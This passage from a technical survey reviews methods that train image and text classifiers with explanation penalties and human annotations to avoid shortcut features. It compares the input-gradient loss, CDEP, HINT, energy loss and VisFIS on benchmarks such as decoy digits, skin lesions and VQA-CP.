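This produces a series of models that use different evidence for the same task, and an expert can choose among them. The first test used artificial images of 5 by 5 pixels, in which either of two rules predicted the class. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three pixels in the top middle all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third could use neither, and its accuracy was low.

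The method can also avoid a shortcut that nobody has identified. Ross and colleagues added a grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit, whose shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test, compared with 96% on digits without squares. The second model in the series matched the accuracy of the network trained without squares. In another test, they combined flower and tumour measurements in one table, and the first model relied heavily on the flower measurements. Later models did worse on the training data but better on test data without the flower measurements.

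But the method doesn't determine which model to keep. In some cases, the last models for the digits began to use the grey squares again, and on a set of newsgroup posts the test accuracy was unstable between models. To choose one, someone has to inspect the explanations or have test data without the shortcut. In an Alignment Forum review of such papers, Quintin points out that other researchers independently developed a similar method, which trains several models to have dissimilar input gradients.

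Shared evidence is easier to notice here than when separating classes. If the two bird species differ only in the wing, a second model that can't use the wing will confuse them, and its lower accuracy will show that there was no other evidence. The first model, which uses the wing for both species, can still be used.

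## Supervising explanations with human annotations

With find-another-explanation, someone has to choose among several trained models. If that person already knows which feature is misleading, it is simpler to mark it before training, as in the main method of Ross and colleagues.

### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Each training example comes with a binary mask, in which $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ should be irrelevant to example $n$ and 0 otherwise. The loss is

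$$L=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2$$

plus ordinary weight decay. Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is cross-entropy. The second squares the input gradient wherever the mask is 1. If the gradient is (3, −2, 0.5) and the mask marks the last two features, the penalty is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, and the model can rely on the first feature freely.

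This formula uses the gradient of the summed log-probabilities, which worked best in practice, probably because the penalty then still acts on examples that the model classifies confidently. Let $p$ be the probability of the first class in a two-class model, and $z$ the difference between the two class scores. The gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)\nabla z$, while the gradient of the summed logarithms is $(1-2p)\nabla z$. At $p=0.99$, the first factor is about 0.01 and the second is −0.98. However, the second factor is zero at $p=0.5$, so the penalty vanishes there.

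Ross and colleagues also considered requiring large gradients on the relevant features. They decided against it because a relevant feature's gradient should often be small far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be.

Their main test used the digits with grey squares, where the ordinary network had scored 55% after reaching 99.6% in training. The shade of each training square was 255 minus 25 times the digit, so every 7 had a square of shade 80. When the masks marked the squares, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as the network achieves on digits without squares. The table of flower and tumour measurements gave a similar result. Removing the flower measurements from the test data cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but made almost no difference to a network trained with those columns marked.

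Choosing $\lambda$ by validation performance fails here because the validation data normally contain the same shortcut as the training data, so a network that uses the grey squares would still score very well. Ross and colleagues therefore set $\lambda$ by matching the magnitudes of the two loss terms. They found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

Masks can change which rule a network learns even when few examples have them. On the 5 by 5 images with two valid rules, marking the corners made the network switch to the rule about the top row. This took about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, but only 50 if every training batch included some of them. Masks can also reduce the amount of training data needed. With everything except the corners marked, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks, although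 such a mask comes close to specifying the rule.

### Penalising groups of features

A mask works well for a square in a corner. It can't tell a network to ignore the colour of a digit, because the same pixels carry both colour and shape. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, addressed this with CDEP, which penalises scores for groups of features. Contextual decomposition, the method behind these scores, works through the network layer by layer and splits the class scores into two parts:

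$$g(x)=\beta_S(x)+\gamma_S(x)$$

$\beta_S$ is the contribution of the group $S$, and $\gamma_S$ is everything else. CDEP penalises the absolute difference between the group's contribution and a target the developer chooses, such as zero for a group the model should ignore.

To make a network ignore colour, Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of single pixels, which can show colour but not shape. In their training images each digit had its own colour, and in the test images the colours were inverted. An ordinary network and one trained with Ross and colleagues' loss both scored 0.2% on the test. Rieger and colleagues' method, CDEP, raised accuracy to 31.0%, so it reduced the network's reliance on colour, but the network still misread most of the digits.

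The medical example used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them and none of the malignant ones did, so a network could learn that a patch means no cancer. A program marked the patches by dividing each photograph into regions and picking out those whose colour differed strongly from typical Caucasian skin. This saved a great deal of marking by hand, but the rule would probably mark darker skin as well.

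The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and the F1-score on test images without patches, averaged over three runs.

| Training | AUC | F1-score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the patched images | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Input-gradient loss of Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 |

Deleting the patched images from the training data, without penalizing explanations, achieved more than half of CDEP's improvement in F1-score. The poor result for the input-gradient loss is weak evidence against it, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and kept them from searching thoroughly for good settings. The networks, including the one trained with CDEP, had also learned a second shortcut, which was to treat rulers and similar measures as a sign of malignancy. By a rough count, these appeared in 13% of the malignant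 photographs and 5% of the benign ones.

### The dispute over speed

Rieger and colleagues described CDEP as "often orders of magnitude faster" than gradient-based penalties. Erion and colleagues attributed this speed to freezing most of the network and computing its features in advance. Expected gradients can't use this shortcut because the method has to differentiate back to the pixels at every step.

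The supplement to the CDEP paper supports this reply. It gives the following figures for the digits with grey squares, where the whole network was trained:

| Penalty | Seconds per epoch | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 0.027 GB |
| Input gradients | 11.2 | 0.046 GB |
| CDEP | 17.1 | 0.068 GB |
| Expected gradients | 17.8 | 0.046 GB |

CDEP was about as fast as expected gradients and used more memory than either competing method. The claimed large advantage therefore holds only when fine-tuning the last layers of a network.

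### An independent comparison

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) tested six methods of correcting explanations under the same conditions. One of them, HINT, rewards attribution to the right region instead of penalising attribution to the wrong one. The tests used the grey-square digits, the skin lesions, and clothing images with the same kind of square as the digits. The table shows test accuracy.

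| Training | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, images without squares | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Input-gradient loss | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |

The input-gradient loss removed the effect of the squares completely. No method improved accuracy on skin lesions, so the gains Rieger and colleagues found there may depend on the measure or the set-up.

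Friedrich and colleagues then replaced the correct masks with arbitrary ones. On digits, the gain from the input-gradient loss fell from 19.9 points to 3.3, while the gain from CDEP fell only from 18.2 to 17.8. On clothing, CDEP's gain fell from 18.4 points to 12.2. Much of CDEP's benefit in these tests therefore didn't come from the information in the masks. The same pattern has appeared with random annotations in visual question answering.

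### Boxes and masks for images

Many image collections already come with boxes or outlines around the objects, which developers can use as targets for heatmaps. *Tell Me Where to Look* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early method of this kind, called GAIN. It computes a Grad-CAM heatmap $A^c$ in the last convolutional layer and penalises its squared difference from a human-drawn mask $H^c$. A second penalty needs no masks. GAIN erases the highlighted region from the image, runs the network again and penalises any remaining score for the class. If the network can still recognise a dog with its head erased, the penalty pushes the heatmap to grow to include the body.

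Li and colleagues wanted complete heatmaps because they used them to train a segmentation model, which outlines objects. The average overlap between the predicted and true outlines rose from 51.7% to 56.8% with only the erasing penalty, to 59.6% with 200 masks and to 62.1% with 1,464. The first 200 masks accounted for more than half of the gain from masks.

In classification, by contrast, a network may need only part of an object. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared four losses for training classifiers with bounding boxes. Suppose a heatmap has four cells, scaled so that the highest value is 1, and the box covers the first two. The table gives each loss for a map with some heat outside the box and for the same map without that heat.

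| Loss | What it penalises | Map (1, 0.2, 0.5, 0) | Map (1, 0.2, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Any difference from a fully lit box | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Cross-entropy per pixel | Low values inside the box | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Generalised loss of Ross and colleagues | Squared values outside the box | 0.25 | 0 |
| Energy | Minus the share of heat inside the box | −0.71 | −1 |

The energy loss uses the same quantity as Content Heatmap. It reaches its minimum when all the heat is inside the box, so the network can still rely on just one part of the object. The L1 loss reaches its minimum only when heat fills the whole box, including the background in its corners. The per-pixel loss does not change when the heat outside the box disappears, so it does not directly discourage the network from using a shortcut there.

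Rao and colleagues trained networks on PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO. The energy loss gave the best combination of classification score and share of attribution inside the bounding box. The L1 loss did best on overlap with the whole box, which is the property it trains. Using object outlines, they also found that with the energy loss, more of the attribution within each box fell on the object itself, even though training had used only boxes.

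Rough and scarce annotations were enough for the energy loss:

- With boxes on 1% of the PASCAL VOC training images, which is 25 images, the share of heat inside the box rose by up to 23 percentage points and the F1-score fell by 0.3.
- Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them.
- Enlarging the boxes by as much as 50% had almost no effect with the energy loss, but clearly worsened the results with L1.

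Heatmaps from the first layer are the most detailed, but computing them requires a backward pass through the whole network. Applying the penalty at a middle layer instead improved the first-layer heatmaps by a similar amount and made training 1.7 times as fast. A penalty at the last layer also worked well for every network type tested.

Overall, better localisation came with a lower classification score, although some networks improved on both. This trade-off is to be expected when the test images resemble the training images. If bicycles usually appear with riders in both sets, a network that ignores the rider loses useful information.

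The benefit of human annotations is clearer when the background no longer predicts the label. In the Waterbirds-100 dataset, every training image shows a water bird on water or a land bird on land, but the test images also include the opposite pairings. Rao and colleagues supplied bounding boxes for 1% of the training images and averaged results over four runs.

| Training | Accuracy, water birds on land | Accuracy, all images |
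|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| L1 | 51.1% | 69.5% |
| Energy | 56.1% | 71.2% |

The energy loss raised accuracy on water birds on land above 50%, but the network still misclassified 44% of them. When the task was to classify the background, with the area outside the box as the target, the loss also raised overall accuracy, from 80.1% to 83.6%. The same boxes can therefore be used to train a network to rely on either the bird or the background, which a smoothness or consistency penalty can't do.

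Masks are less practical when the relevant region is tiny. *GradMask* (2019) used outlines of tumours in medical scans and reduced overfitting on small datasets. On some tasks, though, the network never reached a suitable baseline accuracy, perhaps because shrinking the scans had erased parts of the tumours.

### Marked words in text

For text, annotators mark the words that support the correct label. *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) trained a language model to judge whether short film reviews are positive, and penalised differences between the model's word attributions and the human marks. It then tested the model on similar reviews and on three collections not used in training: Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and long film reviews. The table shows accuracy when different shares of the training examples had marks. For the three middle columns, those examples were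 picked at random.

| Test data | None | 5% | 15% | 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (as in training) | 94.22% | 94.36% | 94.46% | 93.47% | 94.11% |
| Amazon | 90.72% | 91.57% | 90.06% | 90.28% | 92.02% |
| Yelp | 92.07% | 93.36% | 90.81% | 91.85% | 94.55% |
| Long film reviews | 89.83% | 92.39% | 86.22% | 89.78% | 95.50% |

The marks made no real difference on reviews like those in training, but marking every example raised accuracy by 1.3 to 5.7 points on the other collections. Results were similar on a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The score rose by 2.6 points on data like the training data and by 6.3 points on a new collection.

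Marking 5% of the examples worked better than marking 15% or 50%, and Joshi and colleagues do not fully explain why. Chance may account for part of the pattern, because the averages come from only three runs and the ordinary model's accuracy on long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The choice of examples also mattered. When the program picked the examples in which the ordinary model's top words had the lowest attributions, marking 5% gave 96.50% accuracy on long film reviews, slightly more than marking every example. On artificial tests of particular skills, such as handling typing errors, only marking every example beat ordinary training.

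These gains came from penalising the input multiplied by its gradient. When the attributions came from a separately trained explanation model instead, several versions did worse than ordinary training, and one fell to 74.67% on long film reviews. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this model's explanations were less faithful because, to save compute, they had not trained it for faithfulness.

### What annotations cost

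Joshi and colleagues timed crowd workers on 200 reviews. Labelling a review took 141 seconds on average, marking the important words in a labelled review took 110, and doing both took 263. Marking words in 16 reviews, which takes half an hour, improved accuracy on new collections about as much as labelling 615 reviews, which takes 24 hours.

That comparison makes marks look better than they are, because the first day of labelling achieved little. The new workers labelled reviews differently from the original annotators, and small batches of new labels tended to lower accuracy. One test used pairs made up of a film review and a version that people had edited to reverse its meaning. The model classified both versions correctly in 71.8% of pairs before any extra work, 72.2% after half an hour of marking and 71.6% after 24 hours of labelling. It reached 77.1% after 48 hours of labelling, so labelling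 is a good use of a large budget, while marking suits a small one.

Annotators also disagree about which words matter. In "not a good film", one person may mark "good" and another "not a good". Joshi and colleagues tested a loss that allows for such differences by requiring only that every marked word score higher than every unmarked one. It gave the best result on the new collection of sentence pairs, but did worse than ordinary training on long film reviews. They suspect the requirement is too weak, since a marked word only has to score slightly higher.

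Some disagreements are about values. Many people would mark race as irrelevant to predicting whether defendants will reoffend. When Rieger and colleagues trained a network for this task, they used CDEP to increase the importance of race, so that the network could learn how other features relate to it. The share of Black defendants wrongly classified as future offenders fell from 47% to 39%, and the share of white defendants fell from 22% to 20%. Hiding race from the network reduced the share for Black defendants to 44%.

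Some labels, such as a person's age group, have no definite region to mark, which is one reason Guo and colleagues preferred a consistency penalty. For other labels, the obvious region is too large. If two bird species differ only in wing colour, the L1 loss with a mask of the whole bird penalises a network for relying on the wing alone. The energy loss avoids this, but it can't steer the network from the feet to the wing.

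### Marking only what is wrong

Friedrich and colleagues argue that people usually find it easier to say which evidence is wrong than which is right, partly because the irrelevant area of an image is generally much larger than the relevant one. For example, marking a hospital's stamp on a scan is quick and needs no medical training, unlike outlining a tumour. Marking only part of the irrelevant area may be enough. When the masks covered only part of each grey square, the input-gradient loss still improved results on digits by 19.6 points, compared with 19.9 for complete masks. On clothing, the gain fell from 31.1 points to 24.2.

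A network trained to ignore one shortcut may learn another. In the skin images, a network trained to ignore the coloured patches relied instead on dark corners in the photographs, as its heatmaps showed. Rewarding a network for using the right region does not stop it from also using the shortcut. HINT's heatmaps followed the lesions better than those of the input-gradient loss, but on the clothing images HINT did not reduce the harm from the squares at all. Friedrich and colleagues therefore recommend combining both kinds of feedback.

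### Correcting a model interactively

Since fixing one shortcut can expose the next, it makes sense to annotate in rounds:

1. The program picks some examples and shows a person the model's predictions and heatmaps.
2. The person corrects any wrong labels and marks highlighted areas that should not matter.
3. The program adds these corrections to the training data and retrains the model with a penalty on the marked areas.
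4. They repeat the process until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

The person only has to look for mistakes that the model makes. In the tests by Friedrich and colleagues, the input-gradient loss needed only a few dozen corrections to overcome the grey squares. It also repaired a network that had already trained for 50 epochs and relied heavily on the squares, which CDEP failed to do. But a program, not a person, supplied the corrections, using the known positions of the squares. Real users would first have to notice the shortcut in the heatmaps, and Grad-CAM did not highlight the square on the digits even though the ordinary network clearly depended on it.

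### Annotations from word lists and other models

A word list can replace individual marks in text. Joshi and colleagues took two existing lists of emotional words and treated every listed word in a review as important. This scored 95.83% on long film reviews, about the same as individual marks, and did slightly better than them on the edited film reviews, probably because words like "wonderful" mean the same in any review. It did worse on artificial tests of particular skills, where meaning often depends on more than single words.

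Other models can now produce much more detailed annotations, such as the outlines of anatomy and the word scores from a large language model described earlier. People can then check these drafts. *RADAR* (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the reasoning steps for questions about charts. Two annotators, each paid $15 an hour, corrected the steps and drew boxes around the parts of the chart that supported them. Even with these drafts, the work took 120 hours. *RADAR* produced a dataset rather than a training penalty, but a penalty would need the same kind of annotation.

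Training a model on explanations that people haven't checked is risky. *Reason or Recite* (2026) examined a set of written explanations for training models to detect unusual events in traffic videos. Only 910 of the 3,670 videos had human notes, and people had verified the test answers but not the training explanations. Some explanations contradicted the video or gave the wrong time for an event, and others cited information that the trained model would never see. The researchers regenerated the explanations before using them. A model trained to match the originals would have learned to give reasons that were false or that it had no way of knowing.

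## Where the gains in generalisation come from

Suppose a label $y$ always equals the feature $x_1$, and in the training data a second feature, $x_2$, also equals $x_1$. A linear model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Any two weights that sum to 1 fit the training data perfectly, so a model that uses $x_1$ fits the labels no better than one that uses the shortcut $x_2$.

Now suppose that in the test data $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The model is wrong by $w_2(x_2-x_1)$, and $x_2-x_1$ has variance 2, so the mean squared error is $2w_2^2$. The model's input gradient is simply $(w_1,w_2)$, which makes it easy to see what each kind of supervision does:

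| Requirement on the explanation | Weights | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal attributions | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sparse attributions | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 0 or 2 |
| Correct annotation ($x_2$ is irrelevant) | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Wrong annotation ($x_1$ is irrelevant) | 0 and 1 | 2 |

Equal attributions reduce the error caused by the shortcut but don't eliminate it. Sparsity makes the model rely on one feature but doesn't determine which. If the model is equally likely to rely on either feature, the average error is 1, twice the error with equal attributions. A penalty on changes in the gradient has no effect, because a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere.

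Ordinary training may already give the two features equal weights. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them by the same amount at every step because the features have identical values, so a smoothness penalty has no effect.

With this training data, only the annotation determines which feature the model uses, so a wrong annotation does as much harm as a correct one does good. Gao and colleagues warn that people make mistakes much more often when marking evidence than when labelling, for example by drawing a rough outline that leaves out part of an object. More varied data would also identify the right feature, because a single training example in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ would rule out every solution except $w_2=0$.

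### How a constraint on explanations can save labels

The example concerns a shortcut that fails at test time. Constraints on explanations can also help when the test data resemble the training data, because they leave fewer models to choose among using the labels. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) works out when this happens.

Let $H$ be the set of models that training could produce, and let $\phi(h,x)$ measure how badly model $h$'s explanation of input $x$ violates the constraint. $H_\tau$ contains the models whose average violation over the whole data distribution is at most $\tau$. Training uses $n$ labelled examples and $k$ examples on which it checks explanations. It picks the model with the fewest errors on the labelled examples among those with an average violation of at most $\tau$ on the other $k$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its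 error on new data satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(h)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon_k})+2R_n(H_{\tau+\varepsilon_k})+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

- The first term is the error of the best model that satisfies a slightly stricter constraint.
- $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels on $n$ examples. A set that fits random labels well can also fit accidents of the training sample.
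- The last term allows for an unlucky sample.
- $\varepsilon_k$ allows for the chance that a model satisfies the constraint on the $k$ examples but not on new ones. It shrinks as $k$ grows.

The usual bound without a constraint has nearly the same form, but uses the error of the best model in all of $H$ and the complexity $R_n(H)$. A constraint therefore lowers the complexity term but may raise the error of the best available model. The smaller set doesn't help if it contains no accurate model. The complexity term goes to zero as the number of labels grows, with or without the constraint, so with unlimited labels a constraint can only leave the best achievable error unchanged or raise it.

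The saving in labels can be large in simple cases. For linear models with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Pukdee and colleagues require the weights to point within an angle $\tau$ of a reference model's weights. With 1,000 features and an angle of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), their bound on the complexity falls to about a tenth of its usual value. This term shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of labels, so it reaches a given size with a hundredth of the labels. The last term in the error bound does not shrink, so the overall saving is smaller. The constraint is also very informative here, because a linear model's gradient at any one point gives all its weights.

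For networks with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units, the gradient has to stay within $\tau$ of a reference network's gradient almost everywhere. If the absolute output weights sum to at most $B$, the new bound is tighter than the standard one only when $\tau<2B/(3m)$. With 100 units and $B=10$, $\tau$ must be below 0.067. Requiring smooth attributions is a much weaker condition, and these two results don't show how many labels it would save.

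One condition of the general bound that matters for attribution priors is that the constraint must carry over from the $k$ examples to new inputs. This is easier for an indirect prior, since a program can compute the roughness of an explanation for any unlabelled image. For masks drawn by people, one has to assume that they follow some learnable pattern. Training must also find a model that satisfies the constraint, which adding a penalty to the loss does not guarantee. In Pukdee and colleagues' experiments with small networks, models trained with a plain penalty satisfied the constraint less well on new data than models trained with their method, which alternates between finding a nearby model that satisfies the constraint and training on that model's predictions for unlabelled examples.

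The bound's remaining condition is that the training and test data come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover the shortcut problem. In the two-feature example, every pair of weights that sums to 1 has zero error on the training distribution, so the bound gives no reason to prefer one pair over another.

Their experiments fit the theory's emphasis on scarce labels. For text classification on YouTube and Yelp data, the explanations came from simple rules such as checking a review for the word "delicious". With 150 such explanations and 500 unlabelled texts, their method was more accurate than the alternatives at most of the label counts they tried. The alternatives included training on the model's own predictions without any constraint, so the unlabelled texts alone don't account for the gain.

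### Random cues that worked as well as human ones

The clearest case of an improvement being credited to the wrong cause comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. The model can often guess the answer from the question alone. If the answer to most training questions that begin "What sport" is "tennis", the model can answer "tennis" without using the image. The VQA-CP v2 dataset exposes such guessing by giving each type of question a different distribution of answers in the training and test data.

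Two methods had raised accuracy on this dataset by eight to ten percentage points by making models more sensitive to image regions that people consider relevant. HINT penalises a model for ranking the regions differently from people. SCR penalises a model if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one, or if the region that most supports the correct answer supports wrong answers even more.

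Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with deliberately useless cues. One version inverted the human importance scores, so that the model learned to rely on irrelevant regions. Other versions used random scores, either fixed throughout training or redrawn every epoch. Shrestha et al. also used VQA v2, where the answer distributions stay the same between training and test. The table shows mean accuracy over five runs.

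| Training | VQA-CP, training data | VQA-CP, test data | VQA v2, validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, inverted cues | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, new random cues each epoch | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| SCR, inverted cues | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| SCR, new random cues each epoch | 69.6% | 49.2% | 61.5% |
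| Zero-answer penalty on 1% of the data | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

On the VQA-CP test, the source of the cues changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Models with human cues and models with useless cues were both right or both wrong on 89% to 92% of the questions. Human cues did affect which regions the models used, but without improving accuracy. With human cues, the most influential region was among the three most relevant for 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's, higher than with useless cues.

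Shrestha and colleagues conclude that both methods work by making the model rely less on how often each answer occurs in the training data. Accuracy on that data fell by 8 to 14 points. This reduced reliance improves accuracy on VQA-CP, where the training frequencies are misleading, but lowers it on VQA v2, where they are still correct.

They tested this idea with a penalty that uses neither cues nor explanations. The penalty is a second loss that trains the model to give every possible answer a score of zero. For the correct answer, the two losses add up to $-\log p-\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=0.5$, so the penalty keeps the model from becoming confident. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the data raised test accuracy to 48.9%, about as much as HINT and SCR did.

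Quintin guesses instead that random cues work by shrinking the model's input gradients and so making its behaviour smoother. This may contribute, but the zero-answer penalty achieved the same gain without penalising gradients directly.

Erion and colleagues found the opposite with their random-graph control for gene expression, where scrambling the graph removed the gain. The tests probably explain the difference. Their new patients resembled the training patients, and shrinking all attributions equally did not help significantly, so regularisation that carried no information had little to offer. On VQA-CP, almost anything that weakens a model's reliance on learned answer frequencies raises the score, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether the cues themselves are useful.

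### Four ways to use the same annotations

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, replied that human annotations can help if training makes better use of them. Their models receive an image as a list of detected objects, each described by a vector. The annotation $e$ marks the important objects. To hide an object, the program replaces every number in its vector with −1. The VisFIS method adds four objectives to the ordinary loss:

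1. Sufficiency: the model should give the correct answer $y$ when only the important objects are visible. The loss is $\mathrm{CrossEnt}(f(x_e),y)$, where $x_e$ is the input with all other objects hidden.
2. Uncertainty: the model should be unsure when only the unimportant objects are visible. The loss is $\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{Unif},f(x_u))$, the divergence between equal probabilities for all answers and the model's output on those objects.
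3. Invariance: unimportant objects should have attributions near zero. After scaling the attributions to unit length, the program penalises $\lVert\tilde e_u\rVert_1$, the sum of their absolute values on those objects.
4. Alignment: the attributions of all the objects should match the annotation, as measured by cosine similarity.

Only invariance and alignment penalise explanations. Sufficiency and uncertainty train the model's answers on partly hidden images.

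Ying and colleagues ran tests on CLEVR-XAI, which contains computer-generated scenes with exact annotations, and on GQA and VQA-HAT, which contain photographs. For each dataset, they grouped the questions by their first few words and divided the groups unevenly, so that the shifted test had a different mix of questions from the training data. In an important control, they hid random objects during training and used no annotations.

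| Training | CLEVR-XAI, unshifted | CLEVR-XAI, shifted | GQA, shifted | VQA-HAT, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.37% | 36.80% | 31.80% | 28.76% |
| Hiding random objects | 71.72% | 39.08% | 31.65% | 29.34% |
| HINT | 71.32% | 37.96% | 31.99% | 27.38% |
| SCR | 71.48% | 37.31% | 31.61% | 28.26% |
| VisFIS | 72.82% | 43.78% | 34.88% | 31.21% |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 69.70% | 33.28% | 29.93% | 27.51% |

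VisFIS was the most accurate method on every test, and its whole gain disappeared when the annotations were random. On the shifted CLEVR-XAI test, hiding random objects, which needs no annotations, gave about a third of the improvement. VisFIS helped much less with LXMERT, a stronger pretrained transformer, whose accuracy on the same test rose from 73.76% to 74.83%.

The random control is less decisive than it looks because it harms the model. With random annotations, the sufficiency objective hides the same arbitrary objects in an image every time but still trains the model to give the correct answer. If the object needed for the answer is hidden, the model has to guess from the question, which is the habit the method should discourage. This would explain why the random control did worse than ordinary training. Hiding different random objects each time is a fairer comparison, and VisFIS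 still beat it by 4.7 points on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test.

Ying and colleagues also randomised the annotations for one objective at a time. On the same test, accuracy fell from 43.78% to 36.70% when they randomised the annotations for sufficiency, to 39.58% for alignment and to 41.87% for uncertainty. For invariance, it rose slightly to 44.20%. The invariance penalty is the closest of the four to the original loss of Ross and colleagues, yet it did not benefit from correct annotations in this combination. Alignment, used alone with human annotations, raised accuracy from 36.80% to 41.61%, the best result for any single objective.

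### When resemblance to human explanations goes with accuracy

Across the CLEVR-XAI models, accuracy was only weakly related to the average plausibility of a model's explanations, meaning how much they resemble those people give. The correlation was 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19. Earlier work had assumed that annotations improve accuracy by making explanations more plausible, but the VisFIS model was more accurate than the ordinary model even though its explanations matched the human annotations less well.

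A clearer pattern appeared in about four million individual predictions. Ying and colleagues measured plausibility by the rank correlation between the model's attributions and the human scores, and faithfulness by how the model's confidence changed when they kept or removed the top-ranked objects. Among predictions with highly faithful explanations, the model was right about 90% of the time when the explanation was most plausible and about 12.5% of the time when it was least plausible. When explanations were unfaithful, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy.

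One would expect this, but as Ying and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that more plausible and faithful explanations caused the better answers. The same pattern could appear if the model tends to both find the relevant object and answer correctly when a question is easy.

They also checked whether good reasoning on ordinary data, measured by how well each model met the sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance goals, predicts accuracy on shifted data. Accuracy on ordinary data alone predicted accuracy on shifted data well, with a correlation of 0.863, and adding the three reasoning measures changed this to 0.852. The reasoning measures would therefore have added little to ordinary accuracy for someone choosing among these models.

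### Annotations that pointed at missing objects

Human cues may have seemed useless partly because many were wrong by the time they reached the model. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that only 30% of the GQA training questions they used had all their relevant objects correctly detected. If the detector mistakes a cow for a horse, a cue that points to the right place teaches the model to answer "cow" from the description of a horse. Matching cues by location also marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, although only 2.6 had both the right location and the right content.

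The training inputs were corrected by adding missing objects and fixing misidentified ones. The cues were chosen to match in content as well as location. The table shows accuracy on test questions from a shifted distribution for which the detector had found everything relevant. AttAlign trains the model's attention weights to match the human scores.

| Training | Original inputs and cues | Corrected inputs and cues |
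|---|---|---|
| No cues | 55.92% | 62.54% |
| HINT | 54.83% | 64.17% |
| SCR | 56.13% | 64.34% |
| AttAlign | 55.25% | 66.17% |
| VisFIS | 57.60% | 68.84% |

With the original data, VisFIS raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while the other methods made little difference or lowered it. With the corrected inputs, every method helped, and VisFIS added 6.3 points. Correcting the inputs without using any cues raised accuracy by 6.6 points, so better data helped about as much as the best method of supervising explanations.

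The quality of the cues also mattered. With corrected inputs but cues matched only by location, VisFIS reached 66.40%, 2.4 points less than with accurate cues. For HINT and SCR the difference was under one point, which fits the earlier finding that these two methods make little use of the cues' content.

A model may not need to use the right part of the image even on a shifted test. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) classified each answer by whether it was correct and whether the model had relied on the relevant objects. On a large shifted test made from GQA, a standard model answered 44.60% of the questions correctly, but it had not relied on the relevant objects for two thirds of those answers. The test changed how often each answer occurred, which removed one shortcut but left others. Accuracy on such a test and use of the image can therefore improve independently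 of each other.

### One network, several penalties

Most of these experiments use small or older networks, but in July 2026 Jiao and colleagues compared several explanation penalties on a ViT-B vision transformer. They fine-tuned the same pretrained network for two epochs with each penalty, and once without any. They then tested each version on ImageNet and on variants that included sketches, deliberately difficult photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. DRE trains a model to give explanations that stay consistent across different kinds of data. The table gives accuracy for every test except corrupted images, which have an error score.

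| Training | ImageNet | Corrupted (lower is better) | ObjectNet | Sketches | Difficult photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 81.44% | 40.86 | 36.13% | 35.43% | 16.00% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.15% | 42.03 | 36.55% | 29.29% | 19.59% |
| Composite images | 82.51% | 39.78 | 38.78% | 36.70% | 18.13% |
| Contrastive heatmaps | 82.50% | 38.98 | 39.12% | 35.75% | 19.65% |
| DRE | 78.77% | 49.68 | 35.83% | 33.20% | 13.55% |
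| R2ET | 77.18% | 47.05 | 32.17% | 27.44% | 9.69% |
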